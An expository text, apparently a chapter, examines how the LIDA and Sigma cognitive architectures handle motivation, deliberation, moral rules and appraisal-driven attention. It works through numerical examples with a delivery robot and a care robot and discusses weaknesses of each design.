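Suppose a blue sign marks a charging station, each charge has a value of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The sign's value starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after the first visit, 0.36 after the second and 0.67 after the fifth. Then the station develops a fault, and each visit gives the robot a painful surge with a value of −0.5. The sign's value falls to 0.44, 0.25 and 0.10 over the next three visits and becomes slightly negative only after the fourth. The robot would therefore go back three times after its first bad experience.

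*Model-based* learning stores what the cue leads to and works out the cue's value when needed. If the robot knows that the blue sign marks a certain type of charger, and learns at the depot that this type now causes surges, it can avoid the charger without visiting it again. This takes more computation and depends on an accurate model of the surroundings.

All the numerical values in LIDA decay, many of them along an S-shaped curve. Suppose, for example, that an attraction has the strength 1/(1 + e^(t−10)) after t days without reinforcement. Its strength is 0.99 on day 5, 0.5 on day 10 and 0.12 on day 12. Reinforcement moves it back to an earlier point on the curve. Franklin and colleagues note that some items decay so slowly that they never seem to disappear. A weak attraction would therefore soon fade, while one that the agent had reinforced many times could become almost permanent.

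### Wanting and liking

LIDA distinguishes finding something good from wanting it. The valence of a feeling represents how good or bad the present state is, while incentive salience represents how strongly the agent wants a possible future state. The two usually agree, because agents learn to want what has been good for them, but they can differ.

Suppose the robot has just left the depot with a full battery. Charging now would bring almost no pleasure, perhaps 0.05, but the blue sign still has the value of 0.67 it acquired when charging brought more pleasure. Unless LIDA adjusts this value for the robot's present need, the sign will attract the robot towards a charger it does not need. Similarly, people with an addiction can strongly want a drug they no longer enjoy much.

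Research on reward in animals also separates "wanting" from "liking". Both words refer here to core processes that can operate unconsciously, so an animal can "want" something without consciously desiring it. This suits LIDA, which makes no claim about subjective experience.

The distinction between liking and wanting gives LIDA its own version of Gordon Allport's functional autonomy. Just as a derived goal in NARS can persist after its parent goal has gone, a robot running LIDA can still be drawn to the sign when it no longer needs charge. Permanently fixing the robot's feelings would therefore not fix what it pursues, because it could keep the same likes and still acquire new wants, depending on which cues accompanied the things it liked.

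McCall tested this part of the design with a LIDA agent that reproduced the result of a *reinforcer devaluation* experiment. In these experiments, an animal typically learns that a cue or an action leads to food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and tests whether the animal still responds as before. McCall's agent had to learn which features of its surroundings predicted reward and later revise what it had learned.

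This test is more relevant than the NARS aircraft game because it measures whether the agent stops pursuing something that is no longer good. But it involves only one learned attraction, and it doesn't show how the agent would choose between several strong needs or whether an attraction built up over months would be as easy to revise.

### What has been built

LIDA is partly a theory and partly a program. In 2014, Franklin, Madl and colleagues reported that the program included the cognitive cycle, the broadcast and versions of most of the memories. Feelings, emotions and most kinds of learning still existed only in the theory, though the group had implemented procedural learning in LIDA's predecessor and was working on perceptual learning.

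The same paper describes four agents that replicated results from human experiments. One reproduced the attentional blink. LIDA's refractory period offers an explanation, since a strong broadcast of the first target leaves the second with too little activation to be broadcast. Another replicated Alan Allport's 1968 experiment on when people see successive events as simultaneous. Franklin and colleagues think the results of that experiment are difficult to explain without a mechanism for functional consciousness.

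These replications support LIDA's account of attention and timing, but they provide little evidence about motivation, because the experimenter decided what each participant, human or artificial, should do. A designer who knows the human results can also adjust a model's settings until it reproduces them, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new result.

Later agents tested other parts of the model. *Papers*, the publication list of Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), includes a 2018 article on an agent that learns the meaning of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. In *“Conscious” Multi-Modal Perceptual Learning for Grounded Simulation-Based Cognition*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) combined LIDA with neural networks that learn to generate sensory data, and used these networks to implement perceptual learning across several senses. The table summarises the state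 of the parts most relevant to motivation.

| Part of LIDA | Evidence that it works in a program |
|---|---|
| Competition and broadcast | In the software framework by 2014, with several replications of human experiments |
| Learned attraction to rewarding cues | One agent, in a replication of reinforcer devaluation |
| Perceptual learning | Separate agents, including one with neural networks |
| Formation of new attention codelets | None by 2016, when it was still a theoretical proposal |
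| Self-organisation of the agent's processes | None by 2016, though agents that might show it were in development |

Without the ability to form new attention codelets, an agent is limited in what it can come to care about. A robot could strengthen or weaken its tendency to notice pedestrians, but if it had no codelet that searched for ice, it could not create one from experience. To notice ice, it would have to rely on the *default attention codelet*, which picks out whatever is most active but can give what it selects only a low activation.

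### Whether LIDA has goals

Franklin's definition of an autonomous agent requires it to act over time "in accordance with its own agenda". In LIDA, feelings can supply that agenda without a list of goals. For example, a robot that feels discomfort at low charge and is attracted to charging stations will recharge regularly, even if nothing in its memory represents "battery full" as a goal.

LIDA can still have explicit goals. Its situational model can contain desires, plans and imagined events, such as the parcel arriving at number 14. When the agent makes a deliberate decision, the system creates an *intention codelet*, which brings to attention anything that could help the agent reach its current goal. A robot that has decided to deliver the parcel before charging would then be more likely to notice the right street sign.

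A LIDA agent begins with feelings, acquires attractions and aversions through experience, and then forms goals when it deliberates. A NARS system, by contrast, receives its first goals from a user and judges its satisfaction by comparing them with its beliefs. The designer of a LIDA agent can set the feelings and hope that they lead to suitable goals, but LIDA's memory holds no original goal that the designer could protect from change or enter again.

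This also makes the agent's motives harder to inspect. Suppose the robot keeps driving past number 14. The cause might be a missing intention codelet for the delivery, an intention codelet too weak to win attention, a learned aversion to the street, or a fear of the customer's dog. An engineer would have to examine the robot's feelings, learned attractions and codelets together, because none of them alone determines what it will do.

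Feelings and learned attractions also favour whatever is present or has been rewarding before, so they are a poor basis for a project that takes months. Members of the Memphis group later added long-term intentions and narratives to the model, so that an agent's account of what it is doing and why can guide its actions over longer periods.

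## Deliberation, values and moral rules in LIDA

In a single cognitive cycle, LIDA broadcasts whatever wins the competition for attention and selects an action to suit it. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) hold in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that people make nearly all their decisions this way, including moral ones. But suppose the delivery robot is running late and could save ten minutes by crossing a private garden. It has never done this before, and it has reasons for and against it. For such decisions, LIDA has a slower process that runs over many cycles, based on William James's 1890 theory of the will.

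### Proposals, objections and a timer

James held that people act on any idea for an action that comes to mind, unless it provokes an objection or a rival idea. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with a thirsty person who first thinks of orange juice, but it seems too sweet. The person then thinks of beer, but it is too early in the day. Finally, the person remembers that juice is nutritious, has no further objection, and drinks it.

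In LIDA, attention codelets carry out deliberation. *Proposers* bring options to consciousness, *objectors* bring reasons against them, and *supporters* bring reasons in favour. The first broadcast of a proposal starts a procedure that writes the proposal into the situational model, where other codelets can find it, and creates a *timekeeper*. An objection that reaches consciousness stops and resets its timer, while a supporting reason or a new proposal restarts it. If the timer runs out, even without any supporting reason, the proposed action enters action selection with so much activation that only an emergency is likely to displace it.

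Two features stop the process from repeating endlessly. A codelet loses some activation each time it reaches consciousness, and the timer runs for less time after each restart. The designers also planned a supervising process that would end a long deliberation by choosing an option, but they had not implemented it by 2010.

Deliberation usually begins because a situation seems new. *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents* (Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, 2021) adds that deliberating is itself a behaviour that must win the competition in action selection. It typically wins when no other behaviour has high activation, or in routine cases such as reading a menu. A strong enough impulse can therefore prevent the agent from deliberating about it.

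### Choosing jobs for sailors

Franklin's essay *IDA on Will* describes a working version of this process in IDA, LIDA's predecessor. When IDA had several suitable jobs for a sailor, its proposers chose among them according to different preferences. The scores below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the Navy or the sailor.

| | Low moving cost | Priority | Timely arrival | Total for codelet 1 | Total for codelet 2 |
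|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of codelet 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Weights of codelet 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | | |
| Job A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Job B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Codelet 1 proposes job B despite the late arrival, and codelet 2 proposes job A. They may alternate several times, each time with less activation, until one proposal goes unchallenged for long enough. This process has run in a real program, IDA, although IDA's designers knew in advance which considerations would matter.

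Franklin also argues that the process fits an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Libet found that a brain signal begins about 550 milliseconds before a voluntary movement, but people become aware of their intention only about 200 milliseconds before it. He concluded that the decision starts unconsciously. On Franklin's reading, the signal begins when a proposer starts competing for attention, and the timer for objections runs during the last 200 milliseconds. The model gets the order of events right, but Franklin admits that it does not easily explain why the first step takes so much longer than the second.

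### Are values more than strong feelings?

Franklin and Ramamurthy define a value as a general preference for a situation or an action, independent of the agent's current beliefs and goals. In their account, an agent uses its values to choose between motivations. For example, a robot that values not harming people holds that value even when the street is empty, but it fears hitting a pedestrian only when one is present.

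But they also write that feelings implement values, and that motivations, values and emotions differ mainly in the point of view from which one describes them. So it is unclear whether values do anything that strong feelings do not.

Wallach and colleagues locate values in the learned links between feelings and things, people or situations. Such a link can last for years while the feeling is inactive, but it affects a single-cycle decision only through the feeling it activates. Suppose private gardens always cause the robot discomfort of strength 0.5. At noon its worry about being late is 0.3, so it goes round the garden. At ten to three the worry is 0.8, so it goes through. The robot's value stayed the same, but the stronger feeling determined its route both times, so the robot did not choose between the two motivations.

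IDA's weights fit the definition better. They stayed the same from one sailor to the next, and IDA used them to choose between jobs. They involved no feelings, which at the time existed only in the theory. Values can therefore work without feelings, even though LIDA's designers chose to build them from feelings.

LIDA's values have more influence when the agent deliberates. A proposer weakens each time it wins, so a less active objector can win a later cycle, stop the timer and give the agent time to find another option. For example, discomfort of 0.5 loses to worry of 0.8 in a single contest, but during deliberation the discomfort can delay the robot long enough for it to think of ringing the owner's bell.

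These values are not necessarily good. Wallach and colleagues point out that an agent can develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group, so a prejudice is also a value in this sense. They want explicit rules and later reflection to correct such tendencies.

### How a rule enters a decision

LIDA stores a moral rule in declarative memory as a structure of nodes and links, like other general knowledge. The rule affects a decision only if something in the situation cues it. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, an employee has learned to use Photoshop, an expensive image editor, under the company's licence and feels an urge to copy it to a home computer.

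The proposal to copy the program reaches consciousness and enters the situational model. Because the employee already associates copying with stealing, the proposal cues the rule against theft. An objector combines the rule with the proposal, and the resulting coalition competes for attention. Wallach and colleagues leave the argument unfinished, so the last row of the table shows only one possible ending.

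| What reaches consciousness | Effect on the timer |
|---|---|
| Copy Photoshop to the home computer | Starts |
| That would be stealing | Stops and resets |
| The company would benefit from the work done at home | Restarts with less time |
| Some of the projects would be private | Stops and resets |
| Most of them would be for the company | Restarts with even less time |
| No further objection | Runs out, and the employee copies the program |

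Supporters can also use rules. For example, a duty to finish the company's work on time could restart the timer that the rule against theft had stopped.

A rule becomes linked to feelings through repeated use. If the employee often applies the rule against theft to software, LIDA may form a new node for "don't copy software without a licence". Over time this node acquires links to negative feelings. It can then become active as soon as the employee sees a tempting program and inhibit the proposers that would have suggested copying it, so the idea doesn't come up and the employee no longer has to deliberate.

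Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, call such quick responses judgements and count them, along with deliberation, as part of an agent's moral decision-making. Experience and later reflection can change these judgements. For example, an employee who regrets a snap decision may respond differently the next time.

Some licences allow a second copy at home. After deliberating and approving such a copy at least once, the agent can also learn to make one automatically, in a single cycle. The same learning could turn a bad decision into a habit. If the employee once persuades himself to make an illegal copy, he may make later ones without deliberating.

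### How a rule can lose

The main objection to this design is that a rule should not have to win a competition to count, since other reasons can override it. The outcome depends on how often each side can reach consciousness. Suppose a codelet needs an activation of at least 0.4 to reach consciousness and loses a fifth of its activation each time it does. A rule that starts at 0.8 can reach consciousness four times, at 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. A proposal that starts at 0.7 can do so three times. If the two sides take turns, the rule can counter the proposal each time, and the employee does not copy the program.

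If two supporting reasons are added, each with an activation of 0.45 and able to reach consciousness once, the case for copying has five turns against the rule's four. No objection answers the fifth, so the timer runs out. Both supporting reasons are weak, and neither shows that the copy would be legal.

Even a very strong rule can fail if the timer runs out before the rule's objection is broadcast. If the timer starts at two seconds and each restart shortens it by a fifth, its seventh run lasts about 0.52 seconds. An objection that takes two cycles of 0.3 seconds to recall and broadcast would then arrive too late, however high its activation. A deadline makes this more likely, because LIDA can include a codelet that gains activation as the deadline approaches and keeps shortening the timer.

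A rule can also fail to enter the deliberation. If the employee does not associate copying with stealing, the proposal will not cue the rule. The agent also needs codelets that detect morally relevant facts, such as distress in a person's face or voice, and in 2010 these still had to be designed.

Wallach and colleagues accept much of this. They describe LIDA as "morally neutral" and write that its agents, like people, may act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering others. They aim to take account of as much ethically relevant information as possible in the time available, and do not expect the agent to follow any ethical theory perfectly. They add that a highly active rule will outlast a weak proposal and force the agent to find a better one. For instance, the employee might ask the company to buy a second licence.

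This is a good defence of LIDA as a model of people, because people do talk themselves into things. It is less reassuring for building a safe machine, because the rule determines the action only if earlier learning has made it strong enough, which the architecture does not ensure.

Wallach and colleagues also rely on the agent to learn from the results of its decisions. Any surprise that an expectation codelet brings to attention strengthens or weakens the action in future. But a stolen program usually installs and runs as expected, so this learning would reinforce the theft. The agent would learn the right lesson only if it had also predicted the moral outcome and could find out whether it had wronged anyone. Wallach and colleagues recognise this, since their account of moral learning applies to agents whose expectations include moral results.

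### A care robot with fewer choices

Tamas Madl and Franklin later proposed simplifying the problem by limiting a robot to one kind of work, so that its designers have far fewer possible harms to consider. Their chapter in *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015) distinguishes four levels at which designers can impose limits, and it describes CareBot, a simulated robot that looks after elderly or disabled patients.

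| Level | Example of a limit | Present in CareBot? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Low speed and light loads | Yes |
| Reactive | Perceptions and actions designed for care work | Yes |
| Deliberative | Stored rules and simulated consequences | No |
| Reflection on the rules themselves | A test such as Kant's categorical imperative | No |

CareBot moves around a simple two-dimensional world that contains patients, a kitchen, medicine and a power outlet. It can fetch things, recharge itself and alert a carer if a patient has no vital signs. In one example, it is about to give food to a patient when another patient calls out. It finishes the delivery unless the call signals an emergency. An emergency call has a much higher activation, so it gets the robot's attention.

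Madl and Franklin then imagine that the waiting patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. They suggest a detector for sugary food that activates a feeling of "concern", which leads the robot to ask a carer for help. This needs no deliberation, but the designers would have to foresee the danger and make the concern strong enough to win attention.

If no carer is available, the robot has to weigh the patient's right to choose against his health, and might ask him to wait. It would need to imagine both actions and compare their consequences. LIDA could not yet do this in 2015, because the process IDA had used to choose jobs had not been rebuilt in it and the workspace for imagined actions was not developed enough.

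Simulating consequences also takes time, especially when an action affects many people. Madl and Franklin would therefore limit how many people the robot considers and how long it spends, and have it choose based on its feelings when a dilemma exceeds those limits. The robot would then rely on feelings in some of the dilemmas where careful comparison matters most.

Madl and Franklin's most direct protection against a moral rule losing out is a set of *moral tests*. Before adding a function, programmers write simulated situations and specify which outcomes are acceptable. They rerun all the tests after every change. If a new recharging function made the robot leave a fallen patient to charge its battery, the test for falls would fail and alert the programmers. Madl and Franklin suggest taking further tests from court cases and UNESCO's collections of medical ethics cases.

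The tests could also run while the robot is in use and switch it off if it fails one, for example because it has learned a harmful habit. This safeguard does not have to compete for the robot's attention. But it covers only situations someone has thought to test, and switching off a care robot could itself harm a patient who needs help.

Trappl's introduction to the book mentions a stricter view, which Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord defend. They would place the ethical system between any higher-level cognitive system and the robot's sensors and motors, so that a forbidden action would not reach the motors even if LIDA selected it.

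### Long-term intentions and life stories

A rule can also fail to guide action because the agent forgets it. The Memphis group's work on long-term intentions is relevant here, though the group aimed to explain coherent long-term action in general. Kronsted and colleagues use the term *distal intention* for a goal that the agent cannot fulfil at once, such as getting a doctorate. They describe the mechanisms in detail but report no experiment with them.

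An option becomes a distal intention when the agent commits to it, with or without deliberation. Someone who sees an empty fridge may decide at once to go shopping tomorrow. In LIDA, committing is an internal action that places a representation of the intention in the situational model. If that representation wins the competition for attention, it is broadcast, and the agent can then store it in its memories. The system usually also creates an intention codelet, which fades slowly.

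The intention then changes what the agent notices and wants. A student who wants a doctorate may start wanting to take an exam she dislikes, because it brings the degree closer. Each relevant experience can strengthen the intention, which makes her notice more such experiences.

Commitments also serve as reasons during deliberation. In one of Kronsted and colleagues' examples, a parent learns that a son's favourite toy is back in stock. The parent's wish to be more loving than their own parents is a reason to buy it. An earlier decision not to buy from companies that exploit workers then becomes an objection, and the parent drops the idea.

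Both reasons draw on the parent's *self-narrative*, a causal story that links important memories and explains why the agent acts as it does. LIDA builds it gradually from memories that often reach consciousness, using patterns from stories the agent has heard, such as that of the reluctant hero. A self-narrative fits Franklin and Ramamurthy's definition of a value better than a passing feeling does, because it can favour the same choices for years. But it can be as harmful as any other value. For example, people who see themselves as victims tend to notice whatever confirms that view, which strengthens it.

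Commitments can still lapse. LIDA deletes an intention codelet whose activation falls below a minimum, and the codelet stays active by bringing relevant things to consciousness. If its activation starts at 0.8 and halves every 60 days without a relevant event to reinforce it, it reaches a minimum of 0.1 after 180 days, and any further decay deletes the codelet. This is reasonable for ordinary projects, since a student who has not thought about her doctorate for half a year may well have given it up, but it works badly for safety rules, because some of the most important ones concern events that happen once in several years. The intention may survive in declarative memory after its codelet is deleted, but then the agent has to recall it and raise the objection before the timer runs out.

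## Appraisal and attention in Sigma

Sigma uses two general calculations to determine what matters, whereas the designer of a LIDA agent has to supply a feeling or a codelet for each kind of thing that should matter to it. One calculation measures how much an event has changed the system's expectations, and the other measures how far the present state is from a goal. Rosenbloom, Jonathan Gratch and Volkan Ustun added them to Sigma in 2015 as a first step towards emotion, and used the results to direct attention.

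The group's practical aim was to build virtual humans for training simulations and games. *Towards Truly Autonomous Synthetic Characters with the Sigma Cognitive Architecture* (Ustun and Rosenbloom, 2016) includes appropriate emotions among six abilities such characters need. It notes that researchers using two older architectures, Soar and ACT-R, mostly built their emotion models outside the core. In Sigma, appraisal is part of the core and uses the same machinery as memory and perception.

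### Rules and probabilities in one network

A Sigma model consists of *predicates* and *conditionals*. A predicate is a relation whose values the system tracks. In one of Ustun and Rosenbloom's examples, one predicate records which objects are visible, and another gives the probability of each horizontal position for an object. Conditionals link predicates. Some work in one direction, like if-then rules. For example, if an object is visible now, it is added to the list of objects seen so far. Others pass information both ways, as probabilistic reasoning requires.

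Sigma turns all of these into a factor graph and solves it by passing messages. Suppose the delivery robot's memory gives a courtyard gate a probability of 0.8 of being open. A lamp beside the gate is green 90 per cent of the time when the gate is open and 20 per cent of the time when it is closed. The robot sees a green light. Two messages arrive at the part of the network that represents the gate, and Sigma multiplies them:

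open: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

closed: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.947 and 0.053. Now suppose the route through the courtyard works 95 per cent of the time if the gate is open and 10 per cent of the time if it is closed. Sigma multiplies again and sums over the two states of the gate:

0.947 × 0.95 + 0.053 × 0.10 ≈ 0.905

In a network without loops, messages in each direction are enough to get exact answers. If the network has loops, the messages may have to circulate until their values stop changing, and the answers may be approximate.

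The messages are functions made of flat or sloping pieces. In MIRI's interview *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, Rosenbloom explains that such functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and that a designer can restrict them to represent probabilities or symbols. For instance, a true-or-false fact needs only the values 1 and 0.

*The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System* (Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun, 2017) lists "functional elegance" as one of Sigma's aims, which means getting many abilities from a few general mechanisms. Appraisal is a good test of this aim because using a single network would have little benefit if every emotion needed a separate module.

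### From probabilities to actions

Sigma's cognitive cycle has five phases: input, solving the graph, decision, learning and output. In the decision phase, Sigma chooses an *operator*, which can be an outward action such as ringing a bell or an internal step such as imagining a move. A special predicate holds a value for each operator in the current state, and Sigma normally selects the one with the highest value.

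Control has three levels. The *reactive* level covers a single cycle. The *deliberative* level is a sequence of cycles in which the system applies one operator after another. If it cannot choose the next operator, perhaps because two tie, it reaches an impasse and moves to the *reflective* level, where it works on the choice as a separate problem. Rosenbloom's earlier architecture, Soar, handles impasses in a similar way.

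A goal in Sigma is a desired distribution over the values of a predicate. Suppose the robot represents the parcel's location with three values: on board, with a neighbour, and with the customer. Its current belief might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and its delivery goal would be (0, 0, 1). Sigma can compare the two directly because both are distributions over the same three values.

Sigma has a narrower idea of a goal than NARS, where any event can have a desire-value and the system continually derives new goals. In Sigma, the modeler specifies the desired distribution. The system can still work on intermediate steps by choosing operators, but a step does not automatically become a new goal with its own evidence.

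### Expectedness

The first appraisal variable is expectedness, which Sigma measures through its opposite, surprise. Sigma compares the contents of a part of long-term memory before and after learning from an event. The more the contents change, the more surprising the event is.

The idea comes from *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, in which Itti and Baldi define surprise as the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing some data. They recorded where people looked while watching television and video games. Of all gaze shifts, 72 per cent went to places more surprising than average, and the figure rose to 84 per cent for places that all the viewers chose at the same time. If most of a picture is unsurprising and a few spots are very surprising, well under half of it will be above average, so 72 per cent is more than chance would produce.

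Itti and Baldi measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. It becomes infinite when an observer gives some probability to an event that previously had none. This would be awkward in Sigma, where symbolic knowledge often contains zeros. Sigma uses the *Hellinger distance* instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. For an old distribution p and a new one q, it is

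surprise = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The sum runs over all possible values. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and the surprise is 0. If they do not overlap, the sum is 0 and the surprise is 1.

Take the gate again, with beliefs of 0.8 for open and 0.2 for closed. The robot finds it closed. For illustration, suppose learning moves its beliefs a quarter of the way towards what it saw, so that they become 0.6 and 0.4. Then

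√(0.8 × 0.6) + √(0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.976

surprise = √(1 − 0.976) ≈ 0.16

If the gate had been open, the beliefs would have moved to 0.85 and 0.15, and the surprise would have been only about 0.05. The table covers five visits by the robot.

| Visit | Gate | Belief in "open" before | Belief in "open" after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Closed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
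| 3 | Closed | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Closed | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Open | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

By the fifth visit, an open gate is more surprising than a closed one. This requires no rule about gates, and the same calculation would work for the position of a pedestrian or the sound of a word. However, it works only where the system learns, so a part of memory that never changes cannot register surprise.

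The measure also depends heavily on how fast the system learns. Suppose a faulty neon sign is on half the time, at random, and the robot has nothing more to learn about it. If the robot's beliefs move a quarter of the way towards each observation, starting from 0.5, every flicker produces a surprise of about 0.09, more than an open gate did on the first visit. A robot that attended to surprise would keep looking at the sign. If its beliefs moved only a hundredth of the way, the surprise would be about 0.004 and the sign would attract little attention, but the robot would also take much longer to notice that the gate was now usually closed. Sigma learns by gradient descent, which adjusts memory in small steps, and a fixed step size would make this trade-off unavoidable. In Itti and Baldi's version, an ideal observer would change its beliefs less and less as evidence accumulated.

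### Desirability

The second variable compares the current state with the goal. Sigma uses the same sum for two measures. The sum itself, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures *progress* as similarity to the goal. The Hellinger distance, which is calculated from the sum, measures the remaining *difference*.

With a current belief of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) about the parcel and a goal of (0, 0, 1), only the last value contributes:

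progress = √(0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.45

difference = √(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.74

If a message then changes the robot's belief to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), making it fairly confident that the customer has the parcel, progress rises to 0.84 and the difference falls to 0.40. When the robot is certain of delivery, progress is 1 and the difference is 0. NARS makes much the same comparison when it computes satisfaction, but it compares two expectations for one event, while Sigma compares whole distributions.

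When a goal allows more than one outcome, comparing distributions can make the difference from the goal larger once the robot learns which outcome occurred. Suppose the customer is equally happy for the parcel to arrive at home or at a neighbour's, and the designer writes the goal as (0, 0.5, 0.5). If the robot knows that the customer has the parcel, the difference is 0.54. If it considers the customer and the neighbour equally likely to have it, its belief matches the goal exactly and the difference is 0. A designer who notices the problem can avoid it by using a predicate with only two values, delivered and not delivered.

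The measure also ignores how close one value is to another. A parcel at the customer's gate and a parcel at the bottom of a river are both at the maximum distance of 1 from the goal "with the customer", because neither location overlaps with it. The measure also ignores how much a goal matters, so a late parcel and an injured pedestrian could each produce a difference of 0.74. LIDA's feelings can have different strengths for such events, while a Sigma designer would need to add weights.

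### Attention within a cycle

At the reactive level, Sigma uses the appraisals to decide which parts of its messages to represent in detail. A message about a visual field can cover hundreds of locations, and Sigma has to multiply and sum over all of them. It can reduce this work by keeping full detail where attention is high and merging the rest into larger, averaged regions. Human vision is similarly sharp only at the centre, and engineers have used the same principle to compress video.

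Surprise produces what psychologists call bottom-up attention, which comes from the stimulus. Comparison with the goal produces top-down attention, which comes from what the system is trying to do. One simple way to combine two scores between 0 and 1 is to add them and subtract their product, so that either can make the total high. The table applies this to what the robot can see on its way to number 14. Goal relevance means similarity to the goal for a thing the robot is looking for, and difference from the goal for a state it should correct.

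| What the robot sees | Surprise | Goal relevance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reading "14" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Pedestrian, no goal of a clear road | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Pedestrian, with a goal of a clear road | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Lamp post | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Surprise draws more attention to the pedestrian than to the lamp post, but the pedestrian gets more attention than the street sign only after the designer adds a goal about the road. The system can't tell a danger from a novelty by surprise alone, so its safety depends on which goals it has.

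Suppose the visual field has 16 by 16 locations, so a detailed message has 256 regions, and the system attends to a block of 4 by 4. If it extends the edges of the block across the whole field and merges everything outside, the message has six columns and six rows, or 36 regions, about a seventh as many. Each message would then have 220 fewer regions to process. But the system has to compute the map of attention first. If that takes as much work as processing four full messages, or 1,024 regions, the method saves work overall only from the fifth message on. It therefore suits a network that sends many large messages about the same field, but in a small problem the extra computation can exceed the saving.

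Merging can also hide what should attract attention. Suppose a pedestrian appears in one of 20 merged locations, and the evidence for a person is 0.9 there and 0.01 in the other 19. The average is about 0.05. If the system moved its beliefs a quarter of the way, as before, the surprise at the pedestrian's location would be 0.28 when learning from the detailed message but 0.03 when learning from the average. The designer can prevent this by computing surprise from the full image before merging, though this gives up some of the saving.

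In the five-phase cycle, learning comes after the system has solved the graph and chosen an operator, so surprise that depends on learning can guide attention only from the next cycle onwards. This delay is small if cycles last about 50 milliseconds, as Rosenbloom has aimed for. A robot moving at two metres per second would cover ten centimetres in that time.

### Attention across cycles

At the deliberative level, Sigma can select only one operator at a time in a given state, so the sequence of operators is the scarce resource. Desirability can help by giving each operator a value based on the state it is likely to produce. Suppose the robot is outside number 14 with three options.

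| Operator | Predicted location (on board, neighbour, customer) | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ring the customer's bell | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.89 |
| Try the neighbour | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.22 |
| Wait | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.22 |

The robot rings the bell. When a goal is a single definite outcome, progress is the square root of that outcome's probability, so choosing the operator with the most progress is the same as choosing the one most likely to achieve the goal. This is sensible, but it is no different from ordinary decision-making. The neighbour could hand over the parcel later, but that option scores no higher than waiting because the comparison includes only the predicted state, not what might follow from it.

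Progress is more informative when a goal has several parts. The 2015 work used a simple visual field to show surprise and attention to locations. It also used the Eight Puzzle, a standard AI test in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. The puzzle suits the method because its goal specifies the contents of nine cells, and Sigma can compare each cell with its target. If five cells match, the average progress is 0.56, and a move that brings a sixth into place raises the average to 0.67.

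If the model instead treated each arrangement of the board as a single value, progress would be 0 for all but one of the 181,440 arrangements reachable from the goal, so it would give no guidance until the puzzle was solved. Sigma computes progress automatically, but the designer's choice of predicates determines how useful the result is.

Progress can also be a misleading guide. Many Eight Puzzle positions can be solved only by moving a tile out of its correct place and putting it back later. A system that always chose the move with the most immediate progress would never do this and could go back and forth between two positions. It then needs to look further ahead or learn from experience which moves eventually lead to a solution. Sigma can look ahead using its reflective level, and its reinforcement learning arises from gradient descent combined with suitable knowledge, as Ustun and Rosenbloom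 explain.

The difference measure connects Sigma to one of the oldest AI programs, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959. That program found a difference between the current state and the goal, then looked for an operator that would reduce it. Sigma extends the comparison to uncertain states. As with NARS, a sceptic could drop the word "emotion" and call surprise a learning signal and desirability a search heuristic without changing how the program runs.

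The visual field and the Eight Puzzle are small and self-contained. They show that the two variables behave as intended and can be computed from structures Sigma already had, but not that appraisal helps an agent with many goals in an unpredictable world, which is the situation that motivated the idea.

### One appraisal process over a changing interpretation

Gratch had developed a model called EMA (EMotion and Adaptation) with Stacy Marsella, and he brought it to the project. It follows Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus's version of appraisal theory and is meant to explain how emotions change from moment to moment.

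Marsella and Gratch describe people startled by a bird that flies into the room. Within seconds, the people's reactions pass from surprise through fear and self-defence to relief, and then to concern for the bird. EMA models this sequence with a single appraisal process. Another possible explanation is that people have two, a quick one that produces the initial alarm and a slow one that produces the later feelings. EMA maintains an interpretation of the situation, which includes its beliefs, desires and plans and the causal links between them. A single set of fast, automatic rules appraises the current interpretation. Perception can change the interpretation almost at once, while reasoning changes it more slowly. When the person realises it is only a bird, the interpretation changes, and the same rules that produced fear now produce relief.

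Sigma uses this division. Its memory network holds the interpretation, and the architecture computes surprise and desirability from it in each cycle. The calculation is the same whether the new information came from a camera or from ten cycles of thought. If the robot's interpretation of a shape on the pavement changes from a child to a bin, the appraisal changes too, without a second system having to correct the first.

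In LIDA, a mistaken appraisal can win the competition for attention because a strong codelet produced it. Sigma has fewer ways to go wrong at that stage because its appraisals follow directly from its beliefs and goals, but it has no protection against a mistaken belief. If the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to the shape being a child, the appraisal will treat the shape as a bin.

### Curiosity, delay and later versions

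Surprise concerns how memory changes, so it gives little information about a place the system has not yet examined. Ustun, Rosenbloom and two colleagues later added *familiarity* and *curiosity*, described in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (2021). Their example is a character that searches for items in a virtual world built with the Unity game engine. The character cannot measure its progress by looking at an item it has not found, and may have to explore.

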